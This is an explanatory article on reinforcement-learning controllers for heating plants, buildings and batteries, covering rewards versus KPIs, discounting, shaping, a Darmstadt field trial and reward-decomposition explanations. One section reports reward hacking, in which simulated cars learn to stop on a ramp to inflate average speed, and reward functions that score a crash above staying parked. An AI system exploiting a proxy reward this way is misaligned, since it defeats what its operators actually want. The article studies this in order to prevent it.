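# Trust and interpretability of reinforcement-learning controllers: reward functions, performance indicators and human override

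## What a reinforcement-learning controller is and what its operators need to know

A reinforcement-learning controller (RL controller) runs a physical system, such as a heating plant, a building or a battery, using a rule that a computer has learned from a numerical score. The engineers who build it decide what earns a high score, for example low energy bills and warm rooms. Training, usually in a simulator, then adjusts the rule by trial and error to raise the score earned over time. The learned rule is commonly a neural network, a large array of numerical weights, so the people responsible for the plant have to supervise a controller whose operating rule no person wrote.

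### Control loops and the layers above them

Most of the control in any plant is older and simpler than reinforcement learning. A control loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target value called the setpoint, and moves a valve, damper or heater to close the gap. A household thermostat is a simple example. The standard industrial version, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, calculates its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed at which the error is changing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC), describes a typical rooftop unit. Its loops hold the supply air at 55 °F (about 13 °C) all year. The heating setpoint for the rooms is 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 am to 10 pm and 60 °F overnight.

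The local loops run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer wired to the sensors and actuators. A supervisory controller above it determines which machines run, when, and at what setpoints, and the PLC carries out its commands.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four ways to use RL in a control system: it can tune an existing PID loop, replace the loop, work jointly with a controller that plans ahead using a mathematical model, or issue setpoints and schedules to the controllers below it. Most field tests have used the last arrangement. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted 206 tests of advanced controllers in real buildings and laboratories. In 148 of them, the new controller adjusted setpoints while ordinary device-level loops handled the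 remaining control.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, a test plant with an industrial heating network. The RL controller acts every 180 seconds. It switches two combined heat and power units and a boiler off or to one of two setpoints, and it sets a heat store to charge, discharge or idle. Because the PLC still sequences the pumps and valves and regulates the temperatures, an RL controller in this position can't open a valve in the wrong order, though it can choose a wasteful setpoint.

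### Learning from a reward: a battery with solar panels

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning is easiest to learn from a small example. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (Butt and Schäfer, 2024) uses a building with rooftop solar panels, a battery, and a grid connection with changing prices.

The *state* is what the controller observes at each step: the energy in the battery, the current price, and the net demand (the building's consumption minus the panels' output). The *action* is what the controller can do, which here is to charge the battery, discharge it or leave it alone. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps each state to an action. The *reward* is the number that scores each step. For this building, it could be the money earned in that hour, or the money spent, counted as a negative number.

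A controller that maximised each hour's reward separately would never store anything, because selling surplus power always pays more right now. Training therefore maximises the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

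The choice of γ can change what the controller does, as an invented example shows. At 2 pm the panels produce one kilowatt-hour more than the building uses. The controller can sell it for 8 cents, or store it to avoid buying a kilowatt-hour for 30 cents at 7 pm, five steps later. If we ignore battery losses and all other hours, storing has a Q-value of 0, since no money changes hands at either time, and selling has a Q-value of 8 − 30γ⁵. With γ = 0.99, the Q-value of selling is about −20.5, so the best policy stores the energy. With γ = 0.7, it is about +3, so the best policy sells, although the household ends the day 22 cents poorer than if it had stored the energy. The prices, battery and reward function are the same in both cases, so an operator who knew only that the controller "minimises cost" could not predict whether it would store or sell.

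How does a computer find Q-values without anybody working them out? One classic method, Q-learning, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, give the rule. Rearranged into two parts, with *s* for the state, *a* for the action and *s′* for the state that follows, it reads:

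$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma\,\max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

Here *y* is a better-informed estimate: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action *b* in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards *y*. Suppose the estimate for selling at 2 pm starts at 0, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The controller sells and receives 8 cents. If its current estimate for the next state, an empty battery at 3 pm, is −28.8, then *y* is about −20.5. The old estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to about −2, and repeated updates close the remaining gap.

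If an engineer sorts charge, price and net demand into ten bands each, this building has 1,000 states, and the whole policy fits into a table that a person could read with patience. Real plants have too many states for such a table. The Darmstadt controller observes three temperatures in each heat store, the factory's heat and electricity demand, running times, operating modes and energy prices, nearly all of them continuous, and it chooses among 81 combinations of actions. For problems of this size, a neural network replaces the table, and people can no longer read the policy directly.

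### Why the policy is hard to read

The two established alternatives to RL leave more written documentation. *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management* (Nagy, Henze and colleagues, 2023) compares them with RL by what each needs to act.

Rule-based control needs measurements and a list of rules. The rules for the battery might be to charge whenever there is surplus solar power and discharge whenever the price is above 25 cents. Anyone on the night shift can check whether the battery is following them. The rules can be poor, and a complicated plant needs more of them, but operators can read each one.

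Model predictive control (MPC) needs measurements, a forecast and a mathematical model of the plant. At each step it computes the best sequence of actions over the coming hours or days, carries out the first, and repeats the calculation with fresh data. Engineers write the objective and the limits explicitly into the calculation. They can also inspect the plan and see, for example, that a battery is holding its charge at 5 pm because the forecast price is higher at 7 pm.

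A basic RL controller feeds the current state into its network and gets an action out, without producing a plan that anyone can inspect. Limits such as a maximum temperature typically enter only as penalties in the reward during training. The finished policy therefore doesn't state them explicitly, and Nagy and colleagues write that one should expect violations. They also estimate that RL needs on the order of years of data to learn a building policy, while calibrating an MPC model takes days or weeks of data. RL's advantages are that it computes quickly once trained, needs no hand-built model (at least in its basic form), and can adapt. But in a simulation of a medium-sized office building that Nagy and colleagues cite, well-designed standard rules did as well on energy use as either RL or MPC.

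MPC and RL controllers differ in readability by degree, though. An MPC controller whose plant model is itself a neural network loses much of its readability. Mulayim and colleagues tested an RL controller that learns a model based on building physics and plans with it, and they call the boundary between the two methods blurry. Asking which parts of a given controller a person can inspect is more useful than asking which family it belongs to.

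Three terms for this kind of access are often confused. *Interpretability* is a property of a policy that a person can read to work out what it will do, as with a short decision tree or the 1,000-row table. An *explanation* is an account of a policy given by a person or by software, such as a ranking of the inputs that most influenced an action. An explanation can be wrong without changing what the policy does. *Transparency* is disclosure of facts about the controller, such as its reward function, training data, test results and known limits. A supplier can disclose all of these facts about a network that no one can read, or keep a readable decision tree secret.

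The literature on interpretability uses its terms inconsistently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, uses "transparent" for policies that are readable by design, and Butt and Schäfer use it the same way for models in general. But Saulières also uses "interpretable policy" for simple models that researchers train to imitate an opaque network. For an operator, these models are explanations, because the opaque network still runs the plant and the simple model may behave differently. Butt and Schäfer expect experts to want explanations that show which inputs matter most, and laypeople to want explanations that give causes and something they can act on.

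### Where RL controllers run

Most RL controllers have never run on real equipment. Khabbazi and colleagues found 638 papers on RL for HVAC without a field test and 16 with one. *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings*, a review of studies published since 2019, reports a much higher share of real deployments, 23%, probably because its papers were selected differently. It still describes deployment as limited. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most studies on traffic management, railways and river flow also stop at simulation.

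Existing field tests are short. Before their own trial, Mulayim and colleagues knew of only 43 days of peer-reviewed RL testing in homes. They then ran an RL controller and an MPC controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant setpoint, RL saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy and MPC saved 18.1%, but the confidence intervals (2.6 to 38.3% and 4.4 to 30.9%) are too wide to tell which controller saved more. The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL, once early on, while it was still adapting. MPC kept them acceptably comfortable.

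At least one company says it has gone further in industry. In October 2025 the automation firm Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated RL controllers were directly running acid gas removal, which strips corrosive gases from raw natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Its engineers trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them section by section, and the plant's existing safety interlocks stayed in force, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. The same article gives preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and solvent and about 5% in power. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* noted that a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement, so these figures show that the controllers run but are weak evidence of how well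 they perform. In experimental research, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports that an RL controller has controlled the vertical position of the plasma in a real fusion device.

In *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings*, Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues (2025) at VTT, the Finnish state research centre, examined what holds back wider use of RL controllers in buildings. They reviewed the literature and ran no trial. They established that AI-based products for building control are already on the market, then examined how thoroughly such applications had been tested in practice, how studies had kept controllers safe while they continued to adapt, whether the solutions could spread to more buildings, and how developers had dealt with ethics. They found few real implementations and a lack of long-term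 studies. Most work covered only heating or only cooling, although building managers have to run both alongside a building's other systems. They found no systematic ethical analysis of RL control systems. As one way forward, they suggest training controllers in digital twins, which are detailed software copies of buildings, before using them in real ones.

A review like this can include little practical detail because few of the underlying papers report it. Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 13 of their 104 field papers gave the costs of deploying, operating and maintaining the controller or discussed the difficulties. RL controllers are thus being sold before much evidence has been published, and a building manager offered one today will find hardly any record of how one behaves over several years.

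### The operator's three questions

In 90 simulated days at the Darmstadt plant, the RL controller supplied heat at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 under the existing rules. In three days on the real plant it was slightly more expensive, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the measured shortfall below the target temperature was 3.5 degrees instead of 1.1. Three days from differing starting conditions are weak evidence about costs. The controller also constantly switched the heat store between charging and discharging, and never started the second combined heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues trace this behaviour to missing forecasts, to the weights in the reward, and to a discount factor that undervalues later savings, as in the battery example. They expect that operators used to the old rules may not accept behaviour so different, and add that this can happen even when an RL controller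 performs well.

An operator who watches that store flip back and forth needs to know three things: what the controller was trained to maximise, whether it achieves this in the plant, and whether a person can take over. The first depends on the reward function and the discount factor, which may not match the performance indicators management uses to judge the plant. The second requires measurements from the plant itself, because simulated results aren't enough, as the Darmstadt figures show. Operators also need some knowledge of the conditions under which the controller can be relied on to run without intervention. As for taking over, the PLC in Darmstadt restores the old rules whenever the buffer store leaves its permitted temperature range, and heat moves slowly enough for a person to step in as well. The fusion controller, in simulation, corrected an initial offset of the plasma within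 10 to 19 milliseconds. That is too fast for anyone to intervene by hand, so people have to decide beforehand what should take over and when.

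## How reward functions and performance indicators differ

Managers judge a heating plant by performance indicators such as cost per kilowatt-hour, the temperature of the water it supplies and how long its machines run between stops. An RL controller instead learns its policy from a reward, which can rise while one of these indicators gets worse.

A *reward function* scores each step of operation from the state, the action and the state that follows. Training changes the policy to maximise the return. A *key performance indicator* (KPI) is a quantity measured over a day, a month or a year to judge how well the plant runs. Redefining a KPI does not change the trained policy, but changing the reward function and retraining usually produces a different one.

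*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a performance metric *J* as ranking all possible policies by giving each policy π a score *J*(π). A plant with five KPIs has five such rankings, which may conflict. Training needs a single ranking, so the reward function has to resolve in advance every conflict between KPIs that managers could otherwise settle case by case.

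The choice of KPI can determine which controller ranks higher in a trial. In the Indiana house described earlier, RL saved slightly more energy than MPC. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), apparently an earlier account of the same trial, reports that MPC performed better once the researchers adjusted the savings for the comfort each controller had provided.

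The same quantity can be a KPI in one plant and part of the reward in another. *AI control makes industrial cooling more energy efficient* lists carbon dioxide emissions and wear among the possible reward signals. The Darmstadt engineers also measured emissions but did not include them in their reward.

### Weights as prices

Engineers usually combine several goals into one reward with a weighted sum:

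$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

Each *rᵢ* scores one goal, and each weight *wᵢ* sets how much that goal counts relative to the others. For example, a hypothetical heating plant might have a reward of minus the energy cost in euros, minus 2 for every kelvin-hour of cold supply (one degree below target for one hour), minus 3 for every machine start. An extra start then raises the reward if it saves more than €3 of energy, and leaving the water one degree too cold for four hours raises it if that saves more than €8. An operator who would never accept the second trade-off can tell that the reward is faulty without running the controller.

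The sum also counts a four-degree shortfall lasting one hour the same as a one-degree shortfall lasting four hours. A production process may tolerate the smaller shortfall for four hours but fail during the larger one. Changing the weight cannot fix this, because the problem is how the term measures cold supply.

Electricity and gas have market prices, and maintenance is invoiced. Lademann and colleagues point out that security of supply, energy efficiency and wear have no direct price, so engineers must use judgement to weight them against the monetary terms. At Darmstadt, they weighted only the non-monetary terms and used the existing rule-based controller as a reference for what was realistic. This is a defensible starting point, but the reference controller shows only the compromises made in running the plant so far, which nobody may have chosen deliberately.

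Designers also commonly choose reward weights by trial and error instead. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on RL for self-driving cars and asked the researchers behind some of them how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that answered had written down a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at the result and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. It is hard to tell from weights found this way how much the designers value one objective relative to another, because the weights may compensate for a quirk of the learning algorithm or the test scenario. Their effect in another setting is also unknown. Knox and colleagues accept such adjustments when the designers have learned something about what they want from the policy's behaviour.

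Weights can also come from comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe each imagined run of a system by its totals on a few features, written Φ. For a heating plant, these could be total cost, kelvin-hours of shortfall and number of starts. Someone then states which of two imagined runs is better, and an algorithm looks for weights *w* that fit the answers. One version assumes that the probability of preferring run A to run B is

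$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot\Phi_A - w\cdot\Phi_B)}}$$

so near-ties produce inconsistent answers and large differences produce reliable ones. The two runs differ in at most two features, to make the comparison easier. For a plant manager, this is a more natural task than naming a price for a kelvin-hour.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving. The resulting rewards matched the true reward's ranking of test runs more closely than rewards that a large language model wrote directly. Even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often didn't help the language model. However, the preferences in these tests came from a formula or from another language model, so the results don't show how consistently plant staff would answer.

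### Shaping terms and penalties

Some terms in a reward function describe things that nobody values for themselves. Adding such terms to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes how engineers tuning a particle accelerator add intermediate rewards for getting part of the beam through, because the outcome is known only after a long sequence of adjustments.

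A poorly chosen hint in the reward function can change which policy is best. To help the controller learn to store energy sooner, the engineers of the solar battery in the previous section might add a bonus of 5 cents for every kilowatt-hour it charges. A policy that repeatedly charges and discharges the battery would then collect the bonus every cycle, whether or not the household gains anything.

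In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that avoids this problem, *potential-based shaping*. The engineers choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a value (a different use of the symbol from the one above). The reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* becomes

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the battery, let Φ be 5 cents times the kilowatt-hours stored, and let γ be 0.99. Charging one kilowatt-hour from empty adds 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95 cents. Discharging it in the next step adds 0 − 5 = −5 cents, which counts as −4.95 after one step of discounting, so the cycle earns nothing.

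The same cancellation happens for any sequence of states. Over a long run the shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

provided that γ is below 1 and Φ stays within bounds. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except that of the starting state *s₀*. The policy has no influence on where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policies remain the best. The guarantee covers the ranking of all policies, though it leaves open which one training will reach. If training stops short of the optimum, shaping can still affect which policy it ends on.

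Much published work uses shaping without such a guarantee. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of their 19 driving publications, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for steering straight. None of the eight they studied in detail separated the shaping terms from the outcomes the designers cared about. One team noticed that its cars took poor lines round a track because the reward favoured staying in the middle. Anyone reading such a reward function would conclude that the designers valued driving in the middle.

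Penalties need the same scrutiny. The Darmstadt reward includes a penalty for starting a machine, which represents wear that the owner eventually pays for. It also includes a penalty for ending a training episode early, which has no counterpart in a plant that runs continuously.

### The heating network at Darmstadt

The ETA Research Factory's high-temperature network supplies heat to production processes and to the building. Lademann and colleagues judge its controllers by five metrics. Set beside the terms of the reward, they overlap only in part:

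| Metric | What it measures | Related terms in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operating costs | Electricity, gas and maintenance, with credit for electricity the plant generates | The same costs, in money |
| B. Security of supply | How far the top of the buffer store falls below its target: 70 °C in production mode, 55 °C in building mode | Temperature deviations |
| C. Energy efficiency | Useful heat and electricity out, divided by gas and electricity in | No separate term, though wasted energy raises costs |
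| D. System wear | Mean runtime of the combined heat and power units; the manufacturer's minimum is 3 hours, and longer is better | Switch-on operations and violations of the minimum runtime |
| E. CO₂ emissions | Grams per kilowatt-hour | No separate term |

Two mechanisms outside the reward also shape the controller's behaviour. During operation, a filter on the available actions (an *action mask*) enforces the three-hour minimum runtime. The PLC also falls back to the old rules when the temperature in the middle of the buffer store goes outside 45 to 85 °C in production mode, or 40 to 85 °C in building mode. RL control resumes when the temperature returns to that range.

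This fallback protects the equipment but still allows service to become quite poor. In production mode, the middle of the store can cool to 45 °C before the PLC intervenes, while the target at the top is 70 °C. The evaluation also continues while the old rules are running, so results from a period that includes a fallback reflect both controllers.

The full results show how the reward and the metrics moved:

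| | Better if | Rules, simulation (90 days) | RL, simulation (90 days) | Rules, real plant (3 days) | RL, real plant (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operating costs (ct/kWh) | lower | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| B. Security of supply (K) | lower | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| C. Energy efficiency (%) | higher | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| D. System wear (h) | higher | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
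| E. CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | lower | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Sum of reward | higher | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the RL controller lost 27% less reward than the rule-based controller, and four of the five metrics improved. But the mean runtime of the combined heat and power units fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, which is still above the manufacturer's minimum but means many more starts per hour of running. With the weights the engineers had chosen, the gains elsewhere more than offset the extra starts. A maintenance manager might have weighted the starts differently, and nobody could have seen that disagreement from the total reward alone.

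The heat store constantly switched between charging and discharging. This made the network react more slowly to disturbances, which helped keep it stable, but none of the five metrics counts the reversals. A penalty for switching equipment on wouldn't necessarily apply to these reversals either, since the store was never off.

In the real plant, total reward was higher under the rules (−95) than under RL (−297). Lademann and colleagues attribute the gap to the supply temperature, which fell further below its target under RL. RL did better only on emissions, which are not part of the reward. The loss of runtime seen in simulation almost disappeared, with the units running for 10.8 hours on average under RL and 11.2 under the rules. The simulator had thus underestimated the temperature shortfall under RL and overestimated the wear.

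All of the plant figures are uncertain. A unit that runs for about 11 hours at a time fits at most six or seven runs into three days, so a single unusual day could change the average. The engineers reproduced the same heat demand, electricity demand and operating mode for both controllers, but couldn't give them the same initial state. A controller that starts with a full store can use heat it didn't have to produce, and over three days that can noticeably change the total reward. Lademann and colleagues normalised metrics A to E to make such runs comparable, so those rows are a better basis for judgement than the bottom one. Others can check the results, because *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides the scenario data and the results for RL, MPC and a market-based controller.

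### From a published reward to known behaviour

Each step of the argument needs checking if a supplier argues that an operator knows how a controller will behave because the supplier has published the reward function and the controller maximises it.

A published reward formula, even with its weights, omits much of what training depends on, such as the discount factor, which determined the choice between storing and selling in the battery example. The Darmstadt controller acts 480 times a day. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, a euro saved 24 hours from now would count for less than one cent in training, compared with 62 cents at an equally illustrative 0.999. Lademann and colleagues hold that the objective should cover at least the daily cycle of electricity prices, which it effectively wouldn't at 0.99. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely,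 only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode.

A controller's performance also depends on what it is allowed to adjust. *Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* (2025) compared controllers with the same learning algorithms in two simulated building systems. Controllers that chose setpoints cut discomfort by more than 99% compared with a conventional controller and raised energy costs by about 5%. Controllers that drove the equipment directly cut discomfort by more than 80% and raised costs by 1.8 to 3.2%.

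The claim that the controller maximises its reward is harder to defend, because training can stop at a mediocre policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching RL, demonstrates this in a small simulated world with pits. When the reward for falling into a pit was +20, heading for the nearest pit was the optimal policy, and Q-learning found it in all ten runs. With a reward of +5, training still settled on heading for a pit, although a better policy existed. The developers first mistook this for a faulty reward. An operator watching a badly behaved controller likewise has to work out whether it needs better training or a new reward.

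At Darmstadt, the RL policy beat the rules by that measure in simulation, but a better policy may still exist. The reward sums in the table are undiscounted, while training maximised a discounted return. The engineers tried to reconcile the two by selecting the discount factor that gave the best undiscounted result.

The plant trial is stronger evidence against the claim. A controller that maximised its reward in the plant should have come at least close to the rules, but this one fell well short, although the initial states may explain the gap. It was trained in a simulator that differs from the building. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, reports that an earlier version of the simulator underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6% over 24 hours. The later work reports errors of 6% and 5% over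 two days. However, several calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests errors in the model or in the measurements. Security of supply also depends on the temperature, which can be wrong at a particular hour even when energy totals match fairly well.

Even with complete documentation and excellent training, people may misjudge what the formula rewards. Researchers distinguish the *true reward*, which captures what people want, from the *proxy reward*, which the computer receives. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as a case where the proxy reward for an action in some situation is far higher than the true reward, and training leads the policy to choose that action.

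In the best-known systematic experiment on this, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with a similar-sounding one, or measured it in only part of the system. A heating plant's reward could have any of these faults. For example, it might measure comfort only in the rooms that have sensors.

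In one traffic task, RL-controlled cars had to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal was a short average journey, and the proxy reward was a high average speed. Policies with small neural networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This left the passengers on the ramp stuck but raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down.

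Most people would read "maximise average speed" and "shorten journeys" as much the same instruction. In most of the tasks, hacking occurred even though the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated. The effect of network size is even more damaging to the supplier's argument, because the small and large networks had the same published reward but behaved completely differently.

Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in the true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues chose these proxies to study failure, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. In the video game, better training on one proxy also raised the true score, so larger networks were not always worse. Four years later, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still started from the observation that hand-designed rewards often produce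 unintended behaviour.

### What a documented reward is still good for

The supplier's argument fails, but a published reward function still narrows what an operator should expect. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions using simple arithmetic, without training a controller. They calculated the return of two imaginary drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher return. Knox and colleagues then worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving was still the better choice for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

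Plant staff can run the same test by writing down two plausible weeks, one cheap but with cold water and many starts, the other more expensive but steadier, and calculating which earns more reward. If the result surprises them, they should settle the weights before training begins. Keeping the reward terms separate makes this easier and also allows the explanations by reward component covered in the next section.

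An operator can also learn from what is missing from the reward's list of terms, without understanding the neural network. The Darmstadt reward has no term for emissions, so the simulated 9% reduction in emissions was a by-product of cheaper operation. If prices changed so that the cheapest operation produced more CO₂, the reward would not discourage the increase.

The most developed proposal for keeping such information is the Reward Report, which Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) describe in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* as a document that a system's designers keep updating after deployment. It records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that objective and learning method, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would prove them wrong. Model cards, the established short descriptions of trained models, leave out much of this reasoning. Gilbert and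 colleagues argue that even a series of model cards wouldn't be enough, because a system in use changes its surroundings, and updates then change the system.

An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), applied the idea to energy grids. It named Goodhart's law as the main design risk there. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. The paper forecast cascading power outages and inconsistent service if RL ran energy infrastructure badly, but this forecast was not based on an actual grid failure.

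Gilbert and colleagues' worked examples are a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic simulation, so whether the format suits an industrial plant is a matter of judgement. It seems to suit Darmstadt well. Before the trial, the engineers could have entered the simulator's predictions: a mean runtime of 4.4 hours and a supply deviation of 0.9 K. After three days they would have added the measured values, 10.8 hours and 3.5 K. In the next entry, they would have had to explain why the temperature prediction failed and say whether they meant to change the weights, the discount factor or the simulator before letting the controller run again.

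## Explaining a decision by the parts of the reward

*Reward decomposition* keeps the terms of a reward function separate during training, so engineers can later compare two actions term by term. They might see, for example, that starting a generator would save money but add a machine start. Researchers had already used the method to speed up learning. Erwig, Fern and colleagues then used it to explain a program's choices in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, learning a separate Q-value for each type of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) later gave the method a sound learning rule and a precise definition of an explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

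### Splitting the Q-value

The method starts from the weighted sum of the previous section, with each weight included in its part:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a)$$

*C* is the list of parts, such as cost, supply, wear and emissions. Since the return is itself a sum of rewards, a computer can add up each part separately over time and still arrive at the same total. For any fixed policy π, it follows that

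$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where *Q_c* is the discounted amount of part *c* expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and following π from then on. The policy has to be the same for every part, because the parts only add up if they all describe the same future, with the same machines running at the same hours.

The learning rule ensures this. After each step, the algorithm finds the action with the highest total in the next state *s′*, and then updates every component using that one action:

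$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{b} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',b)$$

$$Q_c^{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_c^{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r_c + \gamma\,Q_c^{\text{old}}(s',a^{+})\big)$$

Adding these updates over all components gives the ordinary Q-learning update, because *a⁺* is the action whose components have the highest sum. With a table of Q-values, splitting the reward therefore doesn't change what the controller learns to do. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component in such a table converges to its correct value under the best policy, provided that the controller keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate decreases suitably. They use the same rule for neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

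An older method, HRA, trains each component on the action that is best for that component alone. Suppose that in the next state, running a generator is worth +4 in cost and −3 in wear, and leaving it off is worth 0 in both. The best total is +1. HRA values the cost component as if the generator ran (+4) and the wear component as if it stayed off (0). No real generator can do both, so the sum of +4 describes an impossible future. In general,

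$$\sum_c \max_b Q_c(s',b) \;\ge\; \max_b \sum_c Q_c(s',b)$$

and HRA tends to overestimate.

Juozapaitis and colleagues showed the consequences in CliffWorld, a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. The HRA controller reached the cell directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure ends the game. HRA calculated the gold component as if the controller would go back for the gold, and the treasure component as if it would still take the treasure, so every move except taking the treasure appeared to lead to both. With the corrected rule, the controller learned the best route, and its component values came close to the exact ones, which the researchers could calculate because the grid is small.

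They also tested a variant that learns the value of the policy followed during training, including its random exploratory moves. The controller stops making these moves in operation, so an explanation based on those values describes a slightly different controller.

### Which reasons suffice

A single component Q-value is hard to interpret, since most of it may be the same whatever the controller does. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore compare two actions. Their *reward difference explanation* of why a controller prefers action *a₁* to *a₂* is the list of differences

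$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

which software can draw as a bar chart. Positive bars are reasons for the chosen action and negative bars are reasons against it.

With ten or more reward types, the chart can overwhelm its reader. The *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens it in two steps. First, the software adds up the sizes of all the negative differences to get the total disadvantage *d*, and finds the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum exceeds *d*. It then leaves out the smallest reason in that set, adds up the rest to get *v*, and finds the smallest set of negative reasons whose total size exceeds *v*. These negative reasons show why the positive set could not be smaller. If several sets are equally small, the software uses the one with the larger sum.

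In an invented example, a heating plant's controller has to choose between starting a generator now and waiting. Compared with waiting, starting changes the component Q-values by +4.0 for cost, +1.5 for supply, −3.0 for wear and −0.5 for emissions. The total is +2.0, so the controller starts the generator. The disadvantages add up to *d* = 3.5. The cost advantage alone exceeds that, so the set of advantages needed to justify the decision contains only cost. Removing cost from the set leaves *v* = 0. Either disadvantage exceeds 0, so the explanation includes only the larger one, wear. In words, the controller starts the generator because the expected savings outweigh all the disadvantages together, and the largest disadvantage is wear. Supply is also an advantage, but the decision would be the same without it.

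Now suppose the plant's managers put more weight on wear:

| | Original weights | Wear weight × 1.5 | Wear weight × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Supply | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Wear | −3.0 | −4.5 | −6.0 |
| Emissions | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total for starting now | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Preferred action | start | start | wait |
| Sufficient reasons | cost | cost and supply | less wear |
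| Main reason against | wear | wear | higher cost |

At one and a half times the original weight on wear, the disadvantages total 5.0. The advantage in cost, 4.0, no longer outweighs them, but cost and supply together come to 5.5. The explanation needs both, because wear alone outweighs cost. At twice the original weight, the total becomes negative and the controller waits. Waiting gains 6.0 on wear and 0.5 on emissions, but loses 4.0 on cost and 1.5 on supply. The gain on wear alone exceeds the combined loss of 5.5.

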